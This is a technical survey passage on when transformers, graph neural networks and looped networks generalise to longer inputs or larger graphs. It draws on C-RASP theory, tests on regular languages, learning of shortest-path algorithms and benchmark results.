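Some tasks look trivial but have no C-RASP program. One is to tell whether a lamp ends up on after a list of instructions, each of which is "on", "off" or "do nothing". This requires finding the last instruction that wasn't "do nothing", which no C-RASP program can do. The task becomes easy if "on" appears only when the lamp is off and "off" only when it is on, because comparing the number of each is then enough. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, found the same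 distinction in checking plans, which are lists of actions meant to reach a goal. They proved a guarantee for domains where each action actually changes everything it is listed as changing. Without that condition, some domains contain the lamp problem.

### What the guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner will length-generalise on any task that has a C-RASP program. For each n, the learner sees the correct outputs for all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. It then picks a transformer that reproduces those outputs exactly and has the lowest, or nearly the lowest, complexity score among those that do. The score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly attention depends on position alone. Length-generalising here means that, for every n above some threshold, the chosen transformer is correct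 on all inputs of up to n tokens.

The proof works by elimination. The task's program corresponds to a transformer-like object with a fixed score, so the learner never has to accept a score above some limit, however large n is. Only finitely many different algorithms have scores below that limit. Each wrong one fails on some input, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are long enough to include that input, so eventually only correct algorithms remain. Parity has no such limit, because whatever the learner uses, such as the list of odd counts, has to become more complex as n grows.

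Actual training sees only a sample of inputs and adjusts weights step by step, so it may not reach the lowest score. It also doesn't explicitly penalise attention that depends on position, though Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights keep this dependence small in wide networks. The theorem doesn't give the length at which generalisation begins. The guarantee therefore gives reason to expect success on tasks with programs, but experiments are needed to test whether ordinary training behaves like the ideal learner.

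### What positional encodings change

Without positional encodings, a transformer language model still has some information about order, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The guarantee for such networks covers the programs described so far. If the network learns a separate vector for each position, the guarantee extends to programs that can also check where a position falls in a repeating cycle, such as whether it is even, and look at a position a fixed distance back.

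With these abilities, a program can tell whether a string of a's has even length by checking whether the last position is even. No program can do this without them, for the same reason that parity fails. Looking one position back also lets a program copy a string in which no symbol repeats, by finding the last symbol it copied and writing the one that followed it. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, transformers with positional encodings extended this copying task to longer strings, but those without them did not.

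Parity still has no program. The proof uses inputs in which the 1s are far apart, with the same number of 0s between each neighbouring pair, so that every 1 falls at the same point in the cycle and has only 0s nearby. The positional checks then give the same result at every 1, and the earlier argument applies.

Positional vectors also need training. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens but started each input at a random place in a window of at least 150 positions, which trained the vectors for later positions without using longer inputs. Their theory doesn't cover rotary encodings, which rotate vectors by an angle that depends on position and are common in current language models.

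### Tests on regular languages

Huang and colleagues tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Nine have a program that uses no positional checks, four have a program only if positional checks are allowed, and four have no program. The networks generalised to inputs of length 101 to 150 on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four.

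Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found a procedure that decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program without positional checks. This let them run a much larger test. They trained transformers without positional encodings on 125 languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols. For another 50 languages with more deeply nested patterns, they trained on strings of up to 200 symbols. They tested both groups on strings of up to 500 symbols. The network had to report the machine's state after every symbol, and the score was exact match.

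In both sets, the networks stayed accurate well beyond the training range on languages with programs, but accuracy collapsed soon after the training range ended on languages without them. A repeat with 100 of the simpler languages, using 100,000 examples instead of 10,000, showed the same pattern.

A program can exist for one language but not for a similar one. One example is the pair of languages whose strings are built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and from "ab" and "aabb". The balance of a string is the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. In "bbaa" it goes 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, so when the balance is −1, a network has to determine whether it is on the way down or on the way back. Every trip below zero reaches −2 exactly once, so a program can compare the number of trips started with the number of times the balance has dropped to −2. If they are equal, the balance is on the way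 back. With "ab" and "aabb", the balance goes above zero instead, and this comparison fails because only some of the trips reach 2. The decision procedure confirms that no other program works either.

Membership in TC0 can't explain these results, since all the languages Huang and colleagues tested are in TC0. Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) make the same point about a wider set of tasks in *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?*, and note that a transformer can copy strings of any one fixed length even though copying in general has no program. Nesting depth doesn't predict success either, since Huang and colleagues' networks succeeded on brackets nested up to 12 deep but failed on the lamp task.

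The successes are closer to a best case than to a typical run. For each language, Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the network settings that did best on the longest test strings, and their main results show the best of five runs that had reached 100% within the training range. Averages over the five runs showed the same divide between languages with and without programs. The selection makes the failures more convincing, because languages without programs failed even with the most favourable settings.

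### How long the training inputs must be

Training inputs guarantee that a network has learned the right rule only if they are long enough to rule out every wrong one. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) calls the shortest such length the length complexity, which depends on the rules the learner considers. In their conference slides, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues give the example of two-state machines that read a's and b's. Any two that differ disagree on some string of at most two symbols, so the seven strings up to that length, including the empty one, identify the machine. Theirs accepts the empty string, "a", "aa" and "bb" and rejects "b", "ab" and "ba", so it must compute parity, accepting when the number of b's is even. Transformers fail to extend parity from 50 symbols to longer inputs, although a learner that considers only two-state machines can identify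 it from strings of at most two symbols.

Chen and colleagues proved that the length complexity of C-RASP programs with one layer of counting grows at most as T², where T is the size of the largest constant in the program. For a restricted class with two layers and K attention heads, it is at most $T^{O(K)}$. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derived bounds for one- and two-layer transformers with other restrictions. Part of their proof shows that the average over a long sequence is close to the average over a random sample of it, so a shorter input can be used in place of a longer one.

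Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that for C-RASP in general, even with two layers, no algorithm can take a program's size and compute a training length that is always sufficient. In their proof, they construct for any equation in whole numbers a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of its different symbols solve the equation. The program can check addition by counting. For multiplication, the string must contain m blocks of n symbols each, and the program checks that the blocks have equal size.

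Their slides use the equation x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴. Its smallest solution in positive whole numbers has w = 422,481. If the program also requires every number to be positive, the shortest string it accepts has more than 10²² symbols, because the string has to spell out the fourth powers. On all shorter strings, the program behaves like one that rejects everything, so no training data could distinguish the two.

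An algorithm that could compute a sufficient length for every program could also be used to decide whether any given equation has a solution, by testing every string up to that length. Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this, so no algorithm can compute the length. The earlier bounds still hold because they cover narrower classes of programs. For example, Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs can't include a condition such as "at most four more a's than b's".

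This is compatible with the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, because a sufficient length exists for each task with a program, even though no general method can find it. The result concerns the worst program of a given size, so we can infer little from it about ordinary tasks. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that it helps explain why trained transformers eventually fail on long inputs. That seems doubtful for tasks as simple as majority, where short strings are enough to rule out other programs of similar size.

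A computable bound does exist if the network rounds all its numbers to a fixed precision, including those inside attention. In the worst case, the necessary length is then exponential in the size of the network. With p bits, for instance, a one-layer network can recognise strings with at least 2ᵖ a's, or 65,536 when p = 16. But such networks can only count up to a threshold, so they can't compute majority at every length.

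Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, added the number of training examples to the picture for these fixed-precision networks. They compare the trained network with the correct one as both read a string. Whether the two have disagreed depends on a series of irreversible stages, at most C of them. If there are N random training strings of up to K symbols, then with high probability

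$$\text{error on longer inputs} \;\le\; \frac{\rho\, B}{N \cdot a(K)}.$$

Here B grows with the size of the networks, ρ is at most 2, and a(K) is a lower limit on the chance that a random string of K symbols passes through all the stages. When K is below C, a(K) is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. When K is just above C, informative strings are so rare that N has to be enormous, and making the strings somewhat longer helps far more than adding more strings.

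One of their test tasks, deciding whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared, shows why. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, while a string of 100 letters does about 98% of the time. In their experiments, longer training strings greatly reduced the number of strings needed for good accuracy at five times the training length. The formula's constants are too large to give useful numbers for real networks, but it suggests how to allocate a limited number of training tokens.

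### Graphs within and beyond a network's reach

Long training examples can also do harm if they need more computation than the network can do. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph. Each training graph had 20 nodes, with an 8% chance of an edge between any two. The networks got almost every new graph of this kind entirely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, or of two separate groups of ten nodes in which every node connects to every other.

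Depth wasn't the obstacle. Ye and colleagues studied a simplified transformer whose layers store their outputs side by side instead of adding them together. They proved that with L layers it can solve connectivity on every graph whose diameter is at most $3^L$. Let A be a table with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge, and for each node paired with itself. An entry of $A^k$ is then positive exactly when a path of at most k edges joins the two nodes. Attention multiplies three copies of its input together,

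$$A \cdot A^{\mathsf T} \cdot A = A^3,$$

so each layer triples the distance covered. Two layers reach nine edges, which is exactly the length of a ten-node chain. They also proved that with non-negative weights, the network must fail on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. Trained networks matched this limit: with two layers they were reliable for nodes up to 9 edges apart, and with three layers up to 27.

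The networks failed on the chains because they had learned a shortcut. Ye and colleagues showed that the weights split into two parts under a symmetry condition, which their trained networks roughly met. One part follows paths by multiplying the table. The other counts each node's edges and predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many. Edge counting works well on random graphs, where nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large component. It fails on the two groups of ten, where every node has many edges but half the pairs aren't connected.

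The training graphs determine which part dominates. If two nodes are connected but lie more than $3^L$ edges apart, the path-following part can't detect the connection. Only the edge-counting part can reduce the error, so training strengthens it. Training on unconnected nodes weakens the edge-counting part, because it wrongly predicts that they are connected. In a one-layer network, both parts grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, and after that the balance of the data determined which one dominated.

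Ye and colleagues then removed every training graph with a diameter above $3^L$. In the one-layer network, the path-following part grew to nearly all of the weights, measured by the sum of their squares. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on 20-node graphs with diameters of at most 9 succeeded on the two chains, and its results on the two groups improved. Including a small share of graphs above the diameter limit did no harm. The simplified network still solved the chains perfectly as long as path-following made up about 90% of its weights by the same measure.

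This was generalisation to graphs of a different shape, not larger ones. The test graphs also had 20 nodes, and their longest paths were no longer than the limit for the training graphs. A one-layer network can reach three edges, but when the researchers trained one only on graphs with diameters of up to 2, it solved test chains of size 2 and failed at size 3. Adding layers to the original networks hadn't helped either, although three layers reach 27 edges and no path in a 20-node graph needs more than 19. The best results came from training on graphs that reached the network's limit without exceeding it.

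## Graph networks: rounds of messages and the size of the graph

A fixed-depth transformer can follow paths in a graph only up to a certain length. In a graph network, information travels one edge per round, but the network can run more rounds on a larger graph. Its accuracy on large graphs depends on how many rounds it runs and how its update rule behaves at nodes whose surroundings didn't occur in training.

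One round has the form

$$h_v^{(t)} = U\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \operatorname*{AGG}_{u\in N(v)} M\big(h_u^{(t-1)}, w_{uv}\big)\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the state of node v after t rounds, N(v) is the set of its neighbours, and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between u and v, such as the length of a road. M turns a neighbour's state and the edge weight into a message. AGG combines the messages by taking their sum, average, maximum or minimum, so it works for any number of neighbours. U then combines the result with the node's old state. M and U are usually small neural networks.

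After one round, a node's state depends only on the node itself and its neighbours. After two rounds it also depends on the neighbours' neighbours, because their information reached the neighbours in the first round. After T rounds it can't depend on anything more than T edges away. Suppose the task is to find each node's distance from a source at one end of a chain of 50 nodes. If the first edge becomes 9 units longer, the correct distance of the far end increases by 9, but the far end's state after 30 rounds stays the same. A network that stops after 30 rounds must therefore be wrong about at least one of the two chains.

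More rounds don't always help. In a ring of six nodes, and in two separate triangles, every node has two neighbours. If all the nodes start with the same state, they receive the same messages in every round and stay identical, so the network can't distinguish the two graphs however many rounds it runs. Marking one node as the source breaks the symmetry. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard graph networks can't find shortest paths without such a mark. In its experiments on graphs of 1,024 nodes, the test error was 0.003 for a design that can single out a node and 0.99 for one that can't.

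### A chain of 5 nodes and a chain of 50

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths by repeating one update at every node:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min\Big(d_v,\ \min_{u\in N(v)}\,(d_u + w_{uv})\Big).$$

This is a round of a graph network in which the state is a single number, the message is $d_u + w_{uv}$, and AGG is the minimum. In a chain of five nodes with edges of length 2, 1, 3 and 1, it proceeds as follows:

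| Round | A (source) | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | ∞ |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

In each round, each of the four edges carries a message in both directions, so four rounds take 32 messages. A chain of 50 nodes needs 49 rounds of 98 messages, or 4,802 messages. With ten times as many nodes, the network needs about 12 times as many rounds and 150 times as many messages. Walking along the chain once would take only 49 additions. The network does more work because every node recomputes its distance in every round, although only one distance changes each time.

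The number of rounds needed depends on how many edges the shortest routes contain, not on the number of nodes. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) measured how many edges separate the source from the farthest node in common test graphs. In random graphs, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, the average was only 2.6 to 4.1 for graphs of 16 to 800 nodes. In the paper's largest mazes, it was 403. A test can therefore use random graphs 50 times larger than those in training and hardly test whether the network runs enough rounds.

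### Fixed and learned numbers of rounds

The simplest choice is to fix the number of rounds in advance. Tang, Huang and colleagues compared networks fixed at 30 rounds with one that learned when to stop (*Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, 2020). They trained the networks on graphs of 4 to 33 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 5,000. The task was to find shortest paths in lobster graphs, which have a long central path with short side branches, so the number of rounds needed grows with the size of the graph.

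In the network that learned to stop, a small additional network reads a summary of all the node states after round k and outputs a number $c_k$ between 0 and 1, the chance of stopping there. The probability of stopping at exactly round k is

$$p_k = c_k \prod_{i<k} (1 - c_i).$$

The network returns the average of its states over all rounds, weighted by $p_k$, and stops computing once the chance of continuing is negligible. If $c_k$ is 0 up to round 19 and 0.9 at rounds 20 and 21, those two rounds get weights of 0.9 and 0.09, and the chance of continuing past round 21 is 1%. Averaging provides a gradient for training, which choosing a stopping point at random would not. Training can therefore adjust the stopping rule along with the rest of the network, even if the data doesn't specify the right number of rounds.

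In practice $c_k$ never reaches exactly 0. Even if it is only 0.001 in every round, the chance of continuing past round 1,000 is just 37%, so Tang and colleagues added a correction that allows much longer runs at test time.

With 30 fixed rounds, the success rate fell from 100% at 20 nodes to 58.3% at 100 nodes and 1.6% at 5,000. With the same kind of layer and learned stopping, the success rate was 100% at every size tested. The number of rounds stayed close to half the distance between the two endpoints, which is the minimum because information can spread from both ends and meet in the middle.

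Learned stopping was not enough on its own. Tang and colleagues also made the layers homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number. Shortest distances have this property, which helps when distances in a large graph exceed any in training. Without homogeneity, the network with learned stopping solved only 48.9% of the problems at 1,000 nodes. When they kept learned stopping and homogeneity but replaced their Bellman–Ford-like layer with each of two standard kinds, the success rates were 1.4% and 2.9%.

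Running many more rounds than necessary also lowered the success rate somewhat. A version that repeated the same layer as many times as there were nodes in the largest graph solved 91.7% of problems at 1,000 nodes. Tang and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated in the unnecessary rounds.

### Imitating an algorithm

A network can also learn from a known algorithm how many rounds to run. In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train a network to reproduce the steps of an algorithm as well as its final answer. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained graph networks to imitate Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search, which finds the nodes reachable from a source by moving outwards one edge at a time. After each round the network had to predict which nodes the search had reached, their current distances, the previous node on each shortest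 path, and whether the algorithm would stop.

The training set contained 700 graphs of 20 nodes, 100 from each of seven families such as grids, trees and random graphs. On graphs of 100 nodes, the best network decided correctly whether to stop 97.8% of the time, and at the end of its run it named the correct previous node for 88.8% of nodes. Training on final answers alone reduced the share of correct previous nodes to 78.8%.

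The table compares this network with the two networks of Tang and colleagues.

| How the network sets its rounds | Training nodes | 20 nodes | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 | 4–33 | 100% | 58.3% | 53.7% | 50.2% | 1.6% (5,000 nodes) |
| Learned stopping, no step-by-step targets | 4–33 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% (5,000 nodes) |
| Stopping learned from the algorithm | 20 | 96.8% | 88.8% | 76.5% | 72.7% | 67.7% (1,500 nodes) |

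The rows aren't directly comparable. Tang and colleagues scored whole shortest-path problems on unweighted lobster graphs. Veličković and colleagues used seven kinds of weighted graphs and scored individual nodes, which is more lenient.

### Where the CLRS benchmark stands

The CLRS-30 benchmark extends this approach to 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Networks train on problems with at most 16 items, and the standard test uses 64. Training may include hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate states.

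Some tests of this kind also make halting easier than it would be in practice. In SALSA-CLRS, a successor with larger and sparser graphs, the baseline networks run for the same number of steps as the real algorithm takes on each test instance, so their scores don't measure whether they can determine when to stop.

Scores on CLRS-30 have risen sharply. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reports averages of 75.8% to 82.9% for three message-passing networks published between 2022 and 2024, and 96.6% for its own network. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, November 2026) reports 97.0% without hints with a separate network for each task, and 97.2% with one network for all 30. Choosing between two designs for each task raised the average to 98.0%, though Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. Hints seem to matter less than they did in 2019. Ten of FloydNet's 30 scores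 come from runs with hints, but Yu and colleagues found that removing hints improved scores on most tasks.

These newer networks keep a state for every pair of nodes, rather than sending messages only along edges. They update the state of the pair (i, k) by combining the states of (i, j) and (j, k) for every possible midpoint j. Their reach can therefore double in each round, as in the transformer construction for connectivity described earlier. Each round requires n³ combinations, which is about 262,000 for 64 nodes but 125 billion for 5,000. A message-passing network on a tree of 5,000 nodes sends about 10,000 messages per round.

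Doubling doesn't help with every algorithm. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before going back. Finding the order in which it visits the nodes is P-complete, so this problem, like circuit evaluation, probably has no fast parallel method. On this task, Mohsenvand runs as many rounds as there are nodes, and one of the two designs then solves every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

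A high score at 64 items doesn't guarantee success on graphs with long paths. Mohsenvand tested trained Bellman–Ford networks on a map of 250 towns, the farthest of which was 63 roads from the source. Shortest paths in the training graphs could have at most 15 roads. The design that averages 97.0% on CLRS-30 carries real-valued states from round to round. After 71 rounds, its three trained copies predicted the correct previous town on the shortest path for only 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns. Every town they got wrong was at least 27 roads from the source.

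Mohsenvand's other design passes only yes-or-no bits and route lengths between rounds, and stops when a round changes nothing. All three copies gave correct answers for every town from round 63 onward and stopped after 71 or 72 rounds. However, the design adds up road lengths by a fixed rule, so the network didn't have to learn the arithmetic. Both designs ran enough rounds to reach every town, but only this one's states stayed accurate.

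Other researchers have also found that discrete states help. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's method, *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning*, gives each node one of a limited set of states and handles numbers separately. According to *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026), it performs perfectly beyond the training distribution on several graph algorithms. However, it depends on hints at every step. Mohsenvand notes that without them, its breadth-first search labels only 79% of nodes correctly on 64-node graphs.

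### Learning the Bellman–Ford update from short paths

All these results are measurements at particular sizes. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved a guarantee that covers graphs of any size. They started with a network that performs one round and has only five weights, a, b, c, p and q:

$$d_v' = \sigma\Big(c\,\min_{u}\ \sigma\big(a\,d_u + b\,w_{uv} + p\big) + q\Big).$$

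The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each node counts as its own neighbour, at distance zero, so that it can keep its old value. When σ has no effect and c is positive, the network performs the Bellman–Ford update if and only if ca = 1, cb = 1 and cp + q = 0.

Eight training graphs are enough to force these values. Four of them consist of a source and one edge of length w. On these, the network outputs cb·w + cp + q, and the right answer is w. Getting two different lengths right requires cb = 1 and cp + q = 0. The other four are two-edge paths on which the algorithm has already run one step, so the middle node starts at its correct distance d. The last edge has length zero, so the output is ca·d and the right answer is d, which requires ca = 1. The extra lengths rule out cases where an error doesn't show in the output because of σ. If every output on these eight graphs is within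 ε/20 of the right answer, then the output on any graph differs from the right answer by at most ε times that answer, plus ε.

A larger network has thousands of weights and many ways to fit a few short paths. Nerem and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta \cdot (\text{number of non-zero weights}).$$

Their training set for K steps of Bellman–Ford consists mostly of paths with at most K + 1 edges and varied lengths. They proved that no network can fit this set with fewer non-zero weights than Bellman–Ford needs. A network close to the lowest possible loss therefore has no extra non-zero weights with which to implement another rule, and each of its K steps reduces to taking the minimum of scaled sums. The varied path lengths force the scales to the right values.

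The theorem states that if the loss is within ε of its minimum and η is small enough, every K-step distance on every graph is correct to within a factor of 1 ± Mε, where M is the number of nodes in the training set that the source can reach.

Gradient descent can't minimise a count of non-zero weights directly, so they used a squared-error loss with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. They trained a two-layer network on two steps of Bellman–Ford, with a few extra paths to help training converge. On random graphs of 100, 500 and 1,000 nodes, its average relative error stayed at about 0.36%, compared with about 2% for a network trained without the penalty. They then ran each network three times in a row to perform six steps. The error stayed between 0.2% and 0.4% with the penalty, but was between 6% and 10% without it.

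The guarantee covers K steps, so finding all the distances in a large graph can require running the network many times. The chain of 50 nodes needs 49 steps, or 25 runs of a two-step network. If each run introduced an error of 0.36% in the same direction, the errors would compound to about 9%. The six-step test showed no such build-up, but it was short.

Wittig and colleagues extended the result with a training set of only K + 1 paths and a penalty that gradient descent can minimise directly. Their test error was about the same at 64 and 1,024 nodes. In their theorem, however, the network must have exactly K layers, and the edge weights in training must grow exponentially with K. They also don't guarantee that training will reach a low enough loss.

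### Unfamiliar neighbourhoods

A node in a large graph may have surroundings that never occur in a small one. If every pair of nodes has an 8% chance of sharing an edge, a node has on average about 1.5 neighbours in a 20-node graph and about 16 in a 200-node graph. In a ring, however, every node has two neighbours regardless of the ring's size.

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) describes a node's surroundings by its d-pattern. If the nodes carry no information of their own, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours. Its 2-pattern also includes how many neighbours each of those neighbours has, and so on. After d rounds of messages, a node's state depends only on its d-pattern.

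Yehudai and colleagues considered the case where every test graph contains a node with a d-pattern that never occurs in training. They proved that if a d-layer network can solve a task that involves predicting a number for a whole graph, then some network with at most d + 3 layers is perfect on the training graphs and arbitrarily wrong on every test graph. Their proof uses the fact that a large enough network can assign any output to each of a finite set of patterns.

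The correct way to count a graph's edges, for example, is to add up every node's number of neighbours and halve the total. If no node in training has more than six neighbours, a network could use the right number for nodes with up to six and 1,000 for nodes with more, and still have zero training error.

The theorem shows only that bad solutions exist, so Yehudai and colleagues also tested which solutions training produces. Accuracy on large graphs fell as their patterns became less like those in training. Training tended to produce solutions that failed on large graphs, even when a solution for all sizes existed. They also showed that penalising large weights doesn't solve the problem in general, because the correct solution for edge counting isn't always the one with the smallest weights.

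The networks trained by Nerem and colleagues generalised even though their test graphs also contained unfamiliar patterns. Nodes in the training paths have at most two neighbours, while nodes in the random test graphs had five on average. Bellman–Ford needs the fewest non-zero weights of any rule that fits those paths, so the penalty used in training leaves no weights for treating other nodes differently. Taking the minimum also helps, because an extra neighbour with a longer route doesn't change it, whereas any extra neighbour can change a sum.

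In Veličković and colleagues' experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of AGG. At 100 nodes, the network that took the maximum of its messages predicted the right previous node 88.8% of the time, compared with 43.9% for averages and 37.3% for sums. Accuracy also depended on the training graphs. A network trained only on random graphs of 20 nodes was right for 63.3% of nodes in 100-node trees, while one trained only on trees was right for 97.3%.

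Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi separated the effect of long paths from that of unfamiliar neighbourhoods. They trained a network on breadth-first search 23 times, with different random seeds, on 6,000 random graphs of at most 16 nodes. Each node received as input the source mark, the set of nodes reached so far, and its number of neighbours, which breadth-first search doesn't need. At test time, the network ran for at least as many steps as the real search takes.

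All 23 copies were perfect on the mazes, where paths reach hundreds of edges but nodes have only about two neighbours. The researchers also built chains of 64 groups, each with 16 nodes that all connect to one another. These graphs are about 77 edges deep on average, and each node has at least 15 neighbours. Six of the 23 copies failed on these chains, although all six had reproduced every intermediate step on every training graph. They followed the search correctly for several rounds, then labelled nodes as reached long before the search arrived.

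The number of neighbours, an input to each node, caused these failures. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set this input to 8 for every node, all the copies became exact without retraining. When they set it to about 15 in a maze, the six copies failed there too. Networks trained without the input succeeded in all 23 runs, but replacing averages of neighbours' states with sums then caused failures in 15 of 23.

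A network with too few rounds will fail on a deep enough graph, but these networks had enough rounds and had followed paths of hundreds of edges in the mazes. Adding 2,000 dense graphs to the training set, none deeper than the deepest graph already there, made every copy exact on the deep chains. The earlier failures therefore came from a lack of crowded neighbourhoods in the training graphs rather than a lack of long paths. Unfamiliar neighbourhoods don't explain every failure, because some of the standard SALSA-CLRS networks, which don't receive the number of neighbours, went wrong at nearly the same round in sparse mazes and dense chains.

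## Repeating one block as often as the instance needs

A graph network can run more rounds on a larger graph because every round uses the same update rule. Looped networks apply the same idea to other inputs, such as strings of digits, lists of swaps or pictures of mazes. Pass k computes $H_k = F(H_{k-1} + E(x))$, where F is the block of layers and E(x) is the input. A small readout network can turn the vectors $H_k$ into an answer after any pass. If the block has L layers, K passes give a depth of L·K.

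A looped network trained with at most 10 passes can run 40, because every pass uses the same weights, whereas a network with seven different layers has no trained weights for an eighth. Whether the looped network's result is right depends on what F has learned. Suppose that whenever $H_k$ holds the correct arrangement of the five balls after k swaps, one more pass gives the correct arrangement after k + 1. Then, by induction, the network is right after any number of swaps.

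The block can see all 120 arrangements when training on short lists, since any arrangement can be turned into any other with at most four swaps. Longer lists are still harder because the block may have to pick out the 37th swap from a list of 40, after never having to choose among more than ten in training.

Adding E(x) on every pass helps with this. Without it, the vectors would have to carry each swap through every pass before the one that uses it. Fan and colleagues trained looped networks with and without this addition, and those with it generally did better on longer inputs, with the clearest gains in adding numbers, counting ones and listing the distinct symbols in a string.

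### Larger mazes with more passes

In an early demonstration, *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained looped networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 squares and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13 × 13. The repeated block had four convolutional layers, which combine each point of an image with the points around it. The network received the maze only once, before the first pass. An answer counted as correct only if it marked exactly the shortest path.

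During training, the block always ran 20 times. The trained networks solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 passes, and more than 70% with 25 passes and no further training.

The researchers also trained networks to report, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. The training strings had 32 bits and the test strings had 40 or 44. At a depth of 44 layers, looped networks solved 31.0% of the 40-bit strings and networks with separate layers solved 24.8%, so sharing weights made only a small difference by itself. When the looped networks ran more passes than in training, they solved more than 90%. Their outputs for the first bits became certain in the early passes and those for the last bits only at the end, much as if a simple program were reading the string in order.

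In a third experiment, networks trained on 600,000 easier chess puzzles also did better on harder ones when given extra passes. In all three tasks, every training example got the same number of passes, so training did not link the number of passes to the size or difficulty of the problem.

### One pass for each digit

Fan and colleagues made this connection explicit. In their training, an input of length n gets n passes, and the network learns only from the final answer. They chose tasks where one short program can perform a single step and repeating the step gives the answer. Parity as a whole has no known short program in RASP-L, which has no loops, but a single step of it does. That step shifts the string one place to the right and combines whichever bit arrives at the answer position with the running answer. For the string 1101, the passes go as follows:

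| Pass | Arriving bit | Running answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | odd |
| 2 | 0 | odd |
| 3 | 1 | even |
| 4 | 1 | odd |

Addition also works by repetition. Each pass adds the two numbers without carrying and records the carries separately. The next pass adds these two results. For 3 + 1, which is 011 + 001 in binary, the first pass gives 010 with a carry of 010, the second gives 000 with a carry of 100, and the third gives 100, which is 4. A carry may have to travel through all n digits, so the program runs n + 1 times.

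The trained networks don't necessarily follow these programs, because they aren't trained on the intermediate results. Fan and colleagues expected the networks to learn reusable steps because the training lengths vary. The same block has to produce the answer to some inputs after five passes and to others after six. A rule that makes one unit of progress per pass works for both, whereas separate rules for each length would all have to fit into the same weights.

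They trained on six tasks, starting with short inputs and gradually adding longer ones:

| Task | Training lengths | Passes | Longest test length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1–20 | n | 40 |
| Copying a string of bits | 1–19 | n | 35 |
| Adding two binary numbers | 1–19 | n | 30 |
| Counting ones, with the total in binary | 1–19 | n | 24 |
| Multiplying by a number of one or two binary digits | 1–11 | product of the two lengths | 16 |
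| Listing the distinct symbols in a string | 1–19 | n | 35 |

Fan and colleagues found close to 100% exact-match accuracy at the longest test length in every row. An ordinary transformer with 20 times as many layers as the looped block, which wrote its answer one token at a time, failed at addition and copying on inputs ten digits beyond the training range. A network that shared its weights but always made 20 passes did better than the ordinary transformer on addition, copying and multiplication, but worse than the networks whose number of passes grew with the input.

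The test inputs were only 1.3 to 2 times as long as the longest training inputs, so these results don't establish that the networks learned procedures that work for any length. The method also requires knowing how many passes each training example needs. That number is easy to work out from the digits of a sum, but harder to work out for a question in ordinary language.

### From ten swaps to eighty

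Jung and colleagues used the same scheme for the ball puzzle, with one pass per swap. All four networks in the table below learned the training task of 2 to 10 swaps. The table shows the percentage of puzzles with all five balls placed correctly and, in brackets, the percentage of individual balls placed correctly, for which chance is 20%. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
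|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 1 layer, width 128 | 90.6 (97.5) | 4.6 (36.1) | 0.1 (19.1) |
| Fixed, 7 layers, width 128 | 28.1 (53.9) | 0.0 (20.2) | near chance |
| Looped, 4 layers, width 256 | 99.4 (99.9) | 35.1 (66.1) | 0.2 (22.0) |
| Fixed, 12 layers, width 256 | 38.1 (63.9) | 0.0 (20.7) | near chance |

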